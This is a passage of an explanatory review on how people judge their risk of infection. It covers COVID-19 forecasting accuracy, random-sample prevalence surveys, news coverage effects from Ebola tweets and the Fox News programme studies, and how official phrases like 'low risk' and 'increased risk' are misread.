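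On 16 March, when COVID-19 had killed fewer than 100 Americans, the combined forecast gave about a 45% chance that it would kill more than 250,000 by the end of the year. The recorded total was 336,802. McAndrew and Reich published the results every week and sent them to state and federal health agencies, so officials had a serious warning by mid-March. Later that month, a computer model that the federal government used predicted 81,000 deaths.

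Amateur forecasters sometimes did better than the modellers. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, joined the surveys in April 2020 and later scored eight of the questions. On the four with fixed answer categories, its users had an average Brier score of 0.30, against 0.66 for the modellers. A Brier score measures the error in a set of probabilities, and 0 is perfect. On the other four, the users' median forecast was off by 11% on average and the modellers' by 26%.

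Most of that second gap comes from one question, about daily cases in Georgia. Metaculus scored the modellers on their forecast of 1,044, which assumed that the state loosened its restrictions. They had forecast 487 if it did not, and McAndrew and Reich consider that scenario closer to what happened. Without the Georgia question, the average error is 13% for the Metaculus users and 15% for the modellers.

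Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test, reported in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*. Between January 2019 and March 2020, 562 volunteers, just over half of them public health professionals, answered 61 questions about 19 diseases. The typical volunteer did no better than someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. A weighted average of recent forecasts, which gave more weight to people with good records, had about half the error and beat every individual. It was also well calibrated, which 61 questions on many diseases test far better than four on one pandemic. The group also foresaw the rapid spread of COVID-19.

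Reports of successful forecasts can overstate their accuracy. Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, describes an early February forecast by Good Judgment, a firm that selects amateurs with strong forecasting records. The firm predicted 100,000 to 200,000 reported cases worldwide by 20 March. The total reached 200,000 on 19 March, so the forecast was slightly too low, though impressive for its date.

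McAndrew and Majumder (2024) found in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* that individuals also underestimated the 2022 mpox outbreak. The individuals' combined forecast became more accurate over time and predicted cases two to eight weeks ahead better than three simple statistical models.

### What the case counts missed

Early forecasters had little to work from except confirmed cases, which were a poor guide to infections in spring 2020. In March, British testing concentrated on hospital patients. For *SARS-CoV-2 infection in London, England* (2020), Edelstein, Obi and colleagues tested 1,064 people from a community sample in April and May, including people without symptoms. They found that 2.2% were infected in early April and 0.2% in early May. They estimated that official testing confirmed only 5% to 7.6% of infections.

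The American modellers knew the counts were too low, but probably not by how much. In McAndrew and Reich's surveys, the modellers' combined estimate of the share of infections detected was between 6% and 16%. Some estimates made a year later suggest the share may have been as low as 0.1% in early March, though these too are very uncertain.

Antibody surveys gave firmer figures. They test blood for antibodies that the immune system makes after an infection, so they can find people who were never tested while ill. *Undiagnosed SARS-CoV-2 seropositivity during the first 6 months of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 4.6% of American adults without a diagnosis had antibodies between May and July 2020. That implies 4.8 undiagnosed infections (interval 2.8 to 6.8) for each diagnosed one, so testing had found about one infection in six.

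The ratio of actual to reported infections differs greatly between places. In Hiroshima Prefecture, Japan, *A longitudinal study of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibody seroprevalence in a random sample* estimated 1.7 to 3.5 times as many infections as were reported, although its three rounds found just one, two and seven people with antibodies. Applying London's ratio there would have overestimated infections by a factor of about 4 to 12.

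Results from antibody surveys also come late, because antibodies take a week or more to appear after infection and researchers then need time to collect and analyse the samples. The surveys could show in summer how common infection had been in spring, which was too late to help anyone decide in March whether to visit a relative.

### Testing a random sample

Officials can measure current infections more directly by testing a random sample of the population. The UK's Office for National Statistics started doing this in England on 26 April 2020. It chose households at random and tested people every week for a month and then monthly for a year, whether or not they felt ill. As *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom* points out, the results therefore didn't depend on who wanted a test or could get one.

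The ONS reported that "around 1 in 1,700 people" in England were infected in late May and early June 2020, based on 11 positive results among 19,933 people. The 95% interval ran from 14,000 to 68,000 infected people, or from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 800. The estimates became more precise as the survey grew and infections became more common. The ONS's final weekly report, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2023), put the share infected in England at 2.66%, or around 1 in 40, with an interval of about 10% of that estimate on either side.

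Small changes in the headline figure could still mislead. ITV's *Covid-19 infections in England at highest since start of year, data shows* (2023) reported that infections in Scotland had gone from 1 in 50 people to 1 in 40 in a week. The ONS called the trend uncertain, and the earlier estimate of 105,100 people lay well inside the interval around the new estimate, 91,000 to 190,400.

A separate English study, REACT-1, broadly supports the early ONS figures. *Twin peaks* gives REACT-1's estimate for May 2020 as 0.16% of the population, which falls between the ONS figures of 0.27% for the two weeks to 10 May and 0.06% for the two weeks to 7 June. Neither study tested a perfectly random sample, because people could refuse. In REACT-1's last round, only 15.7% of those invited returned a usable swab. Both studies also left out care homes or hospitals to some degree; the ONS survey covered only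 private households.

"1 in 40" is a measure of prevalence, so it doesn't give a person's own infection risk. It is more useful for judging a gathering. If 20 people meet and each has a 1 in 40 chance of being infected, the probability that at least one of them is infected is

1 − (39/40)²⁰ ≈ 40%.

The average risk of catching the virus over a month would be about 8% if prevalence stayed at 2.66% and each infection lasted ten days. The ONS also published estimates of new infections, but these came out a couple of weeks later and stopped in June 2022.

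In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to latest ONS COVID-19 Infection Survey, UK* (2023), the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse says that even the survey's main results ran one to two weeks behind the daily case numbers. When infections double every three days, a two-week-old figure is too low by a factor of 25. Early in a wave, a biased daily count can therefore be a better guide to what is happening than an accurate survey, provided testing rules stay the same.

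Woolhouse argues that the survey should have begun in the first half of February, because by late April the first wave was already peaking. An earlier start would have helped in March, but perhaps not in February. If 1 in 20,000 people had been infected, a sample of 10,000 would more likely than not have included no infected people.

The survey was also expensive. The ONS puts its direct cost at £988.5 million. Over three years it processed more than 11 million swabs and 3 million blood tests, so it cost roughly £90 per swab, ignoring the blood tests.

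From May 2020, people in England could look up a reasonable estimate of how many people were infected. Few countries had anything comparable. Americans who guessed their infection risk that spring had no such estimate, so their errors don't show that they ignored one.

### After full reporting ended

The ONS published its last weekly estimate on 24 March 2023, and Japan stopped counting every case that May. Such counts had always missed infections, but they gave frequent figures for small areas. In the UK, the ONS's random survey also showed how many infections the counts missed. Woolhouse says it consistently found at least twice as many infections as the official reports.

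Many health authorities now follow COVID-19 mainly through wastewater and sentinel monitoring, in which a fixed set of clinics or hospitals reports its patients. Sentinel reports can show whether an illness is becoming more common, but they miss people who don't seek care. Researchers can use these reports to estimate total cases, as Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues did for August 2023, but they have to assume that the same share of cases reaches the clinics as before. That assumption becomes less likely to hold as people's habits of seeking care change.

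Wastewater testing avoids this problem, because infected people shed the virus into sewers whether or not they see a doctor. But the concentration of virus that laboratories measure also depends on rainfall and on how much virus each person sheds. If the concentration doubles, infections may have doubled, or a new variant may be causing people to shed twice as much. *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England* used the ONS survey's local estimates to study how to infer prevalence from sewage. Without a survey like that, researchers can't regularly check whether the relation between virus concentration and infections still holds.

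Occasional surveys can fill part of the gap. *Estimating COVID-19 incidence and prevalence using lateral flow tests* found that prevalence in England and Scotland peaked at 4.5% on 22 December 2023 and fell to 0.7% by 1 March 2024. A person who still relied on the last ONS figure of 1 in 40 (2.5%) would have underestimated prevalence at Christmas and overestimated it almost fourfold in March. Wastewater or sentinel reports could have shown whether infections were rising or falling, but not reliably how many people had the virus.

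### When to trust an uncertain figure

People can reasonably adopt an official figure if it is likely to be closer to the truth than their own guess, even though hardly anyone can check such figures and most are at least slightly wrong. In June 2020, a man who thought that 1 in 50 people in England were infected should have given up that belief when he read the ONS figure of 1 in 1,700, because even the top of its interval was about one-sixteenth of his guess. If he had thought 1 in 1,000 were infected, the figure would have given him little reason to think he was wrong.

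The precision of a figure is therefore a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. London's count of confirmed cases in spring 2020 came without an interval, but there were at least 13 times as many infections. Someone who knows that a count is too low should correct it, even if she can only guess by how much, because using it uncorrected assumes that testing found every infection.

Recchia and colleagues warn that the experts' poor results are no reason to prefer the views of laypeople, who did worse on every question. But it makes sense to trust experts' estimates more than their confidence in them, and to treat outcomes well outside their forecast ranges as possible.

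Combined forecasts deserve more trust than individual ones, but the public mostly hears from individuals. Recchia and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others in which political experts who had more contact with the media and policy makers tended to be more overconfident. Confident people may attract journalists or seek them out. The experts people see most may therefore give them a poor idea of how uncertain the field is. A published record of each expert's past forecasts would help people choose whom to believe, but there is little time to build one when a disease is new.

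Even an accurate national figure may not fit a particular person. *Estimated SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in the US as of September 2020* (Bajema, Wiegand and colleagues, 2020) found antibodies in under 1% to 23% of people, depending on the part of the country. A woman in one of the least affected places could reasonably have judged her past exposure to be well below the national average. She also knows better than any statistical office how many people she meets, so she can accept its estimate of how common the virus is and still disagree with it about her own risk.

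## How does news coverage change people's estimates?

Most people learn about case counts and forecasts from the news. Coverage can affect their estimates through how much outlets report on a disease, which events they select, and what they say about the danger. Researchers have measured coverage much more often than its effect on perceived infection risk. The best-known studies record what people searched for, what they did, or how many of them died, so we have to infer any change in belief.

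### Which deaths make the news

Combs and Slovic (1979) examined how two American newspapers, one on each coast, covered causes of death in alternate months of a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the results. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides, and those articles were more than twice as long.

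Combs and Slovic then compared the coverage with people's estimates of how many Americans died from each cause. The correlation between estimated deaths and deaths reported in the papers was about 0.70. Both numbers might rise with the real death toll, so the researchers adjusted for it, and the correlations were then 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Among causes that killed similar numbers of people, those with more reported deaths tended to get higher estimates.

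These correlations compare causes of death, so they don't show that people who read more news gave more distorted estimates. Slovic and colleagues also point out that the public's concerns may influence what newspapers cover. Pachur did not find the same distortion in German and Swiss estimates, which is another reason for doubt.

News outlets still choose which deaths to cover in much the same way. According to the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), newspapers overrepresented homicide by a factor of 31 and terrorism by a factor of almost 4,000, relative to their shares of deaths. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* compares 14 risks with their coverage by several major American publishers between 1999 and 2020, and finds far more coverage of sensational risks than of chronic illness. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from*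 (2025) describes a newer comparison of the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News, in which homicides and drug overdoses got more attention than cancer and heart disease.

All three comparisons measure only coverage. The mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, since news is mostly about change, and heart disease kills about the same number of people every week. A new disease will always get more coverage than its death toll so far would justify. The extra coverage can be useful early in an outbreak, when the number of people the disease might infect matters more than the number it has killed.

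### How attention might spread and grow

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes an explanation for why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. It compares information about a risk to a signal passing through a series of amplifiers, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. These include scientists, public agencies, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends.

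Suppose a hospital confirms a town's first case of a new virus. Scientists and officials describe the case, and journalists report some of the details and leave out others. A reader then goes through up to seven steps:

1. She notices only part of what she is told.
2. She works out what the message means.
3. She draws conclusions about the risk, often with mental shortcuts such as availability.
4. She attaches values to it, for example by asking whether the authorities were careless.
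5. She talks it over with friends and colleagues.
6. She decides whether to do anything.
7. She acts, perhaps by cancelling a trip.

If many readers cancel trips, hotels lose money and politicians come under pressure. Journalists report these effects, and the process starts again among people who had ignored the original case. Kasperson and colleagues call these wider consequences ripples. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made the cheese.

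The theory predicts that a large volume of coverage can raise perceived risk even if every report is accurate. Disputes between experts, dramatic presentation and words with frightening associations should have the same effect. Signals about a risk can also weaken as they spread. Kasperson and colleagues use this to explain why the public shows little interest in the risks of smoking and of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses.

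Part of this process has some experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study in which people passed information about a controversial topic along a chain, and the message about its risks grew stronger on the way. But the framework as a whole is hard to test, because it allows every amplifier to strengthen or weaken the signal and can therefore fit almost any outcome after the fact.

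The theory also leaves unclear what the signal is. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* asks whether the theory means that coverage is out of proportion to the risk or that the risk itself has grown. Kasperson and colleagues reject the distinction between a true risk and a socially distorted one. That makes sense if "risk" includes lost sales and lost trust, which depend on how people react. It makes less sense for infection risk, where an estimate of 40% can be wrong however many people believe it. Public alarm can still lower the actual risk, because frightened people stay at home, which slows the spread of the virus.

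### Ebola in America: heavy coverage, few cases

The Ebola scare of 2014 is a useful test of how the volume of news coverage affects people's estimates, because the United States had only four confirmed cases by the end of October. Kelly and colleagues cite a report that the major networks aired 1,000 segments on the disease between 3 October and 5 November. According to the review *Ebola*, US online media mentioned the disease ten times as often as heart disease in September and October.

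In *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015) counted the Ebola videos that Fox News and MSNBC released each day in the six weeks to 31 October 2014. They compared these counts with daily Google searches and about 250,000 tweets about Ebola. Hardly anyone in the United States had the disease, so the searches must have come from curiosity or worry.

Their model treats interest in Ebola as an infection that people catch from the news. In its simplest form,

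searches or tweets prompted per day = β × V × S / N,

where V is the number of videos that day, N is the population and S is the number of people whom a video could still prompt. The constant β is the number of searches or tweets one video would prompt if S were the whole population. Each person who searches or tweets leaves S for good, so the same number of videos has less effect as people get bored. If half of the susceptible people have already searched, the next video prompts half as many searches as the first one did.

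The model estimates that one video initially prompted about 22,000 searches for "Ebola", 4,000 for "Ebola symptoms" and 25 for "Do I have Ebola". That is almost 900 searches for "Ebola" for every one that suggested a fear of being ill. The model accounts for 65% to 76% of the variation in searches and tweets.

The model fitted much worse when Towers and colleagues assumed instead that searches and tweets prompted the videos, accounting for only 32% to 41% of the variation. In three of the five series, the number of videos on one day also helped to predict searches or tweets on the next, but searches and tweets never significantly predicted videos.

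Neither test rules out that the same events caused both the coverage and the searches. When a nurse in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient, broadcasters made more videos and people searched more, but some people would have searched regardless of what Fox News and MSNBC broadcast. Towers and colleagues also used the two channels to represent all news coverage, so the figure of 22,000 includes searches that other outlets prompted.

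Searches measure attention rather than beliefs, but polls also found concern. *Vaccination hesitancy* reports that 68% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about a large US Ebola outbreak within a year. Sell, Boddie and colleagues (2017), in *Media Messages and Perception of Risk for Ebola Virus Infection, United States*, found that news stories often contained messages likely to make the risk seem greater, and suggest that these may have added to the concern. But most of the Americans whom Kelly and colleagues surveyed felt at little risk, and Fischhoff and colleagues found that risk judgements in early 2015 were broadly consistent with the science. Heavy coverage may have made Ebola a national worry without convincing most people that they would catch it.

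People may also discount coverage they consider exaggerated. Beattie and colleagues asked the police employees whether they would accept a swine flu vaccine. Among employees who had made up their minds, 43% of those who thought the media had overstated the threat were willing to have it, compared with 66% of those who thought the coverage was about right. However, employees who already felt safe had more reason both to refuse the vaccine and to find the coverage excessive, which could also explain the difference.

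### Negative stories about COVID-19

The tone of reports may matter as well as their number. In *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?*, Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020) analysed about 20,000 English-language articles and broadcast transcripts from January to July 2020 about vaccines, case numbers or the reopening of schools and businesses. They trained a program on 200 articles that human readers had rated strongly positive or strongly negative, then used it to classify the rest.

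The program classified 91% of stories from major American outlets as negative, compared with 54% from major outlets in other countries and 65% of articles in scientific journals. Adjusting for article length and date reduced the gap between American and foreign outlets from 37 to 25 percentage points. The Independent's *Is the media making you feel worse about Covid?* gives slightly different shares from the same research: 87% for national American media, 51% for international media and 53% for regional American media.

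Part of the gap may come from the method, because the program learned to treat the phrase "White House" as a strong sign of a negative story, and American outlets naturally use it more often than foreign ones. A separate measure without this problem, the share of negative words in each article, was also higher in major American outlets than in foreign ones, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The negativity didn't follow the epidemic. It stayed about the same while new American cases rose, fell and rose again. Outlets also reported increases in cases far more often than decreases, as these ratios from the researchers' article counts show:

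| Outlets | Stories on increases per story on decreases, January–July 2020 | Same ratio, 24 April–27 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Major US outlets | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Other US outlets | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Major outlets elsewhere | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| Other outlets elsewhere | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Sacerdote and colleagues chose the shorter period because American cases were falling, although they report that cases began to rise again around 15 June. A reader who judged the trend by the number of stories would have thought the epidemic was growing throughout the period. The imbalance between stories about rising and falling cases was even greater in major foreign outlets, even though their overall tone was much less negative. Cases were rising worldwide at the time, which may partly explain this.

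A negative tone is also a poor guide to what an outlet tells people about infection risk. Fox News stories were about as negative as CNN's, even though some Fox News presenters played down the virus. A story that accuses politicians of spreading panic is negative, but it may make readers feel safer. Major American outlets ran 8,756 stories that mentioned both Donald Trump and masks, and many of these were probably more about politics than the chance of infection.

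Sacerdote and colleagues didn't measure what readers believed. They argue that outlets were meeting demand for negative news, because the most popular COVID-19 articles in the New York Times were 1.5 standard deviations more negative than the average article in their data. Those articles came from a single newspaper in September and early October, so they can't show what news audiences in general preferred. Readers may also have clicked on them because editors displayed them prominently.

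### Two Fox News programmes

The strongest evidence on the effect of news content comes from natural experiments, which rely on chance circumstances instead of random assignment. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Opinions as Facts*, studied the two most watched programmes on American cable news, *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity*. Fox News broadcast them one after the other, and each had about four million viewers a day in early 2020. Their 2019 transcripts show that they covered similar topics in similar ways.

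Tucker Carlson warned from late January that the virus was a serious threat to the United States, while Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February. Hannity then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against the president. By the middle of March both were treating it as serious.

On 3 April 2020 Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or over who watched Fox News. Hannity's viewers said they had changed their behaviour, for example by washing their hands more often, four to five days later than viewers of other Fox News programmes. Carlson's viewers said they had done so three to four days earlier than viewers of other programmes on the channel, even though both presenters were conservative.

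The survey can't show that the programmes caused the difference, because people who didn't want to worry about the virus may have preferred Hannity. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore looked for differences in viewing that were unrelated to either presenter. They used local figures for how many people have the television on during Hannity's time slot and how popular Fox News is in general.

Differences in evening viewing habits change *Hannity*'s audience more where Fox News is popular. In an invented example, when *Hannity* starts, 50% of televisions are on in one town and 40% in another. If a fifth of the televisions in use in each town are tuned to Fox News, *Hannity* reaches 10% of all televisions in the first town and 8% in the second, a gap of two percentage points. If only a twentieth are tuned to Fox News, the gap is half a point.

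The researchers tested whether COVID-19 deaths followed the same pattern. They controlled separately for evening viewing habits and the popularity of Fox News, and for age, income, politics, health care and other local characteristics. To keep the presenters' appeal from affecting the calculation, they measured evening viewing habits only among people watching other channels, and the popularity of Fox News only outside the two programmes' hours.

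Where *Hannity*'s audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's, there were 26% more deaths by 28 March and 38% more by 4 April. The timing is consistent with the coverage having an effect. The gap between the programmes' coverage peaked in mid-February, the gap in viewers' behaviour in early March, and the gap in case numbers in mid-March. Differences in deaths followed about two weeks later. Long-standing differences between the audiences are unlikely to have produced this sequence.

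The size of the effect is much less certain. A simpler analysis, which compared counties by actual viewing, found only 4% more deaths by 28 March. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that errors in the viewing data may explain part of the difference, and that their method may give more weight to counties with older populations. The method also assumes that evening habits affect deaths only through these two programmes. If people who turn on *Hannity* keep watching afterwards, the estimate also includes the effect of the next programme.

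It is also unclear what viewers did differently. One set of mobile phone data shows at most a small effect on staying at home, about 0.8 percentage points, and a second shows no significant effect. Hand washing and keeping a distance may have mattered more, but the evidence for these comes from what viewers remembered in April.

Bursztyn and colleagues' results show that coverage affected behaviour and probably health, but only suggest that it changed perceived infection risk, because the study did not ask viewers how likely they were to catch the virus. Hannity's viewers may have thought infection unlikely, but they may also have thought the illness mild or seen precautions as a political gesture.

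A separate experiment in December 2020 at least shows that people look to opinion programmes for facts. Bursztyn and colleagues recruited 1,000 people, half of them Republican viewers of Fox News and half Democratic viewers of MSNBC. Participants could win a gift card by correctly guessing an official figure, which for some was the number of COVID-19 cases on a given date. To help them guess, they chose a clip from either a news programme or an opinion programme. About 75% of Fox News viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference. Those who chose a news programme guessed more accurately, though they may have been better informed from the start.

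### Channel numbers

Other researchers have estimated the effect of Fox News as a whole using its channel number on cable. People who flick through the channels from the start tend to watch more of the low-numbered ones. Cable companies gave Fox News different numbers in different places, for reasons that had nothing to do with the virus. If people behave differently in otherwise similar places where Fox News has a lower number, the extra viewing is the likely cause.

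Bursztyn and colleagues cite three studies that used this method, by Simonov, Ash, Ananyev and their colleagues, and all three found effects on health-related behaviour. Simonov's team found that watching more Fox News led people to stay at home less. Ash's team found that it also led people to travel further from home and buy fewer protective goods, such as masks and hand sanitiser. Lowering Fox News's channel number by 38 places raised the average household's viewing by about 11 minutes a week and time away from home by about 3.5 minutes a day.

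That adds up to about 25 more minutes away from home each week for 11 more minutes of Fox News, which seems a lot if the reports on COVID-19 were the only cause. But channel numbers rarely change, so people in places where Fox News had a low number had watched more of it for years, and may already have trusted scientists less when the virus arrived. The method can't separate the effect of those years of viewing from the effect of the coverage in early 2020. Being able to separate them is the main advantage of comparing Hannity with Carlson.

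The evidence on deaths is also mixed. Ananyev's team found a significant effect of Fox News viewing on death rates, while Ash's team found an increase that could have been due to chance. This isn't surprising if programmes on the same channel had opposite effects.

### Party and friends

Many studies found partisan gaps in how Americans responded to the virus. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and Public Health*, found less social distancing in areas with more Republicans, even after allowing for local cases, population density and public policy. In their survey, Republicans rated their own risk from COVID-19 lower than Democrats did and expected a less severe pandemic.

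Barrios and Hochberg (2020), in *Risk Perception Through the Lens of Politics*, used internet searches as a sign of concern. In counties with more Trump voters, people searched less for information about the virus and reduced their travel less. Searches are an uncertain measure of perceived risk, since people who think they already know the answer have no reason to search.

News coverage, party leaders, neighbours and what people already thought of scientists may each explain part of the partisan gap. The difference between Carlson's and Hannity's viewers shows that party alone doesn't determine how people respond. In Ash's survey of 1,480 Americans, Fox News viewers were slower to change their behaviour than other people. Allowing for party reduced this and similar differences by only 25% to 30%.

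Friends can also change people's behaviour, even from a distance. Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2020), in *Social Networks Shape Beliefs and Behavior*, used Facebook data to compare similar people whose friends lived in different places. Those with friends in harder-hit areas reduced their movements more. As the epidemic moved around the country, changes in how badly it affected people's friends predicted changes in their own behaviour, so fixed differences in personality are unlikely to explain the result.

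When someone in Montana hears from a friend in New York that hospitals there are full, she learns little about her own chance of catching the virus this week but more about what could happen in Montana in a month. Whether the story makes her estimate more accurate depends on the period she has in mind. Bailey and colleagues also examined public posts and membership of groups that wanted to end lockdowns, and concluded that friends' experience had made people more aware of the risk. Posts and group membership reflect beliefs more directly than movement data does, but they don't measure how likely people thought they were to be infected.

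### Do frightened people watch more news?

People who follow the news closely may worry more because of what they see, or they may follow it because they are worried. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can avoid this problem by using Fox News's channel number, which can affect how much people watch it but doesn't depend on how afraid they are.

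Another solution is to question the same people repeatedly. Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media Exposure to Mass Violence Events Can Fuel a Cycle of Distress*, followed more than 4,000 Americans for three years after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Those who had seen more coverage of the bombing had more symptoms of stress six months later. People with more symptoms went on to worry more about future attacks and other disasters, and those who worried more watched more coverage of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting.

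Both explanations therefore seem partly right, at least for terrorism. The study measured distress rather than probabilities, and a lasting trait could still make some people both anxious and interested in news. But if the cycle also occurs in an epidemic, a single survey will overstate how much coverage increases worry, because some of the heaviest viewers were already worried before they watched it.

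## How do official messages change people's estimates?

Much of the news about an outbreak starts with officials, who choose what to announce and how to word it. They rarely give the risk of infection as a percentage. More often they call the risk low or say that certain groups are at increased risk, and people have to turn those words into an estimate themselves.

### What people hear in "low risk"

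Words are a poor way to convey a small probability. In 2004 the health researcher Peter Knapp and colleagues told patients taking statins how likely the side effects were, using words for some patients and numbers for others. Under European rules, a "rare" side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people. Patients who read that pancreatitis was rare put their chance of getting it at 18% on average. Those who read the actual figure, 0.04%, also overestimated their chance, but their average was much lower, at 2.1%.

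"Low risk" has no agreed definition, so an official may have 1 in a million in mind while a listener imagines 1 in 100. In a country of 330 million people, the first means 330 infections and the second 3.3 million.

People may also attach a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is severe, according to evidence cited by Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues in *COVID-19*. "A low risk of Ebola" may therefore suggest a higher probability than "a low risk of catching a cold". People are no more consistent when they turn numbers into words. In the Dutch survey of summer 2020, many who put their infection risk at 1 in 1,000 or lower did not call infection unlikely.

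### "Low" in January and "low" in March

When officials call a risk low, they often mean that it is low at the moment. When the CDC announced the first American case of COVID-19 on 21 January 2020, it described the current risk to the public as low. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who led the agency's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters that the virus would eventually spread in American communities but the immediate risk remained low. Four days later Anthony Fauci, a government infectious disease expert, said on television that the risk was still low but could change.

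These statements could all be true and still mislead someone who was planning for April. Suppose the risk of catching the virus in the coming week is 1 in 100,000 and doubles every three days. Thirty days later the weekly risk is

(1 / 100,000) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

A listener who missed the words "at this time", or who expected the risk to grow steadily, would have been badly surprised. The warning that things could change doesn't help much, because it gives no idea how fast or how far.

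Americans who followed the World Health Organization saw higher risk ratings than the CDC's "low". In late January WHO rated the global risk as high, after mistakenly calling it moderate in three daily reports, and on 28 February it raised the rating to very high. The two agencies' ratings were compatible because WHO was judging the danger that the virus would spread and do harm around the world, while the CDC was judging the immediate danger to people in the United States. But a newspaper reader could easily have thought that "low" and "very high" described the same risk.

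It is hard to tell how many people took a message that the risk was low now to mean that it would also be low later. In the American panel of March 2020, about a quarter of respondents put their infection risk over the next three months at 1% or less. Some of them may have been relying on official reassurance, but the survey had no question about what they had heard.

### At increased risk of what?

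British health officials told the public in 2020 that people over 70 were "at increased risk from coronavirus". They meant that older people were more likely to become severely ill if they caught it. There was no consistent evidence that older people were more likely to catch it.

*Ambiguity and Unintended Inferences About Risk Messages for COVID-19* (Holford, Juanchich and Sirota, 2022) reports five experiments on how people understood these messages, with 2,155 British residents. In the first, on 7 April 2020, a random half of the participants saw a National Health Service notice that listed the groups at increased risk. All participants then estimated the chance that a person over 70, a younger adult and a child would catch the virus in the next 30 days, and the chance that each would need hospital care if infected. Finally, they chose what "increased risk" meant from several options.

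95% understood that it meant a greater chance of needing a hospital, but 56% thought it also meant a greater chance of infection. People who thought so put an older person's infection risk at 47% on average, compared with 33% among those who did not. The 56% may be a little high, because the researchers offered the meanings as a list and some people say yes to almost anything on a list.

A person who hears that the old are at increased risk might also conclude that everyone else is safer than they had thought. Holford and colleagues expected this, but found only weak signs of it:

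| Experiment | Thought "increased risk" included infection | Same, after a clearer message | Effect of the original message on estimated infection risk for people it didn't name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2020, 396 people | 56% | Not tested | 7 points lower for children and younger adults* |
| 30 April 2020, 399 people | 55% | Not tested | 7 points lower for children* |
| 28 July 2020, 432 people | 60% | Not tested | 3 points higher for children |
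| 22 February 2021, 474 people | 53% | 46% | Not tested |
| Invented virus, 454 people | 74% | 19% | 4 points lower for women |

*Among participants who thought that "increased risk" included infection.

None of the effects in the last column was statistically significant. They could still be real, because the experiments were too small to detect them reliably. A study would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for women, and this study had about 150.

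The last experiment showed that naming a group changes how people compare the risks. Participants read about a made-up virus called Xora, and some also read that men were "at increased risk" from it. Those who read this message thought a man was 16 percentage points more likely to catch the virus than a woman, a much larger gap than among those who saw no message. The effect on the gap is statistically clear, although the separate changes for men and women are not. This is because comparing two answers from the same person removes the influence of people who give high or low numbers to everything. The message probably raised estimates for men and lowered them for women, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the gap.

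For COVID-19, the misunderstanding mattered more for how people ranked the risks than for how large they thought the risks were. In the April experiment, participants put the chance that a child or younger adult would catch the virus within 30 days at 33% on average, but far less than a third of the British population caught it in all of 2020. A message that lowered the estimate by seven points would have brought it closer to the truth, even though it gave people a false reason to lower it.

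Officials can avoid the ambiguity by naming the outcome. For the invented virus, a message about an increased risk of severe symptoms cut the share of people who thought of infection from 74% to 19%. For COVID-19 in February 2021, similar wording reduced the share only from 53% to 46%, a drop that could be due to chance. Holford and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds after a year of ambiguous messages, which would mean that the wording of the first announcements matters most.

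They also think repeated exposure may explain why estimates for children fell among participants who saw no message, from 29% in early April 2020 to 10% in late July. But infections in Britain had fallen steeply by July, so these participants may simply have been responding to that drop.

Statistics about deaths can cause similar confusion. Joslyn and colleagues note that in December 2020, about 95% of Americans who had died of COVID-19 were 50 or older. An older reader might mistake this for her chance of dying if infected, which was closer to 8% among older people who tested positive at the time. Both figures can be true because they measure different things. If 10,000 older people test positive and 800 of them die, while 42 younger people die, older people account for 800 of 842 deaths, or 95%. Younger readers may wrongly assume that because few of them die, few of them catch the virus.

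In May 2020, Joslyn and colleagues gave 2,664 Americans information about infections, deaths or both in different age groups, either as percentages or as a simple comparison. The researchers conclude that giving infections and deaths together can correct young people's belief that they are less likely than older people to be infected. Younger participants were also more willing to wear a mask after reading, in plain words, that young people made up fewer of the deaths but about as many of the infections. However, perceived risk differed only slightly between younger and older participants, so the bias was probably small to begin with.

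### When officials change their message

Officials have to revise what they say about a new disease, and people who remember the earlier version may pay less attention to the later one. The economists Charlie Rafkin, Advik Shreekumar and Pierre-Luc Vautrey tested this in early April 2020 with about 1,900 Americans. All saw the latest official projection of COVID-19 deaths, and a randomly chosen group also read a reminder that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. This group moved their own estimates less towards the projection and said they trusted the government less.

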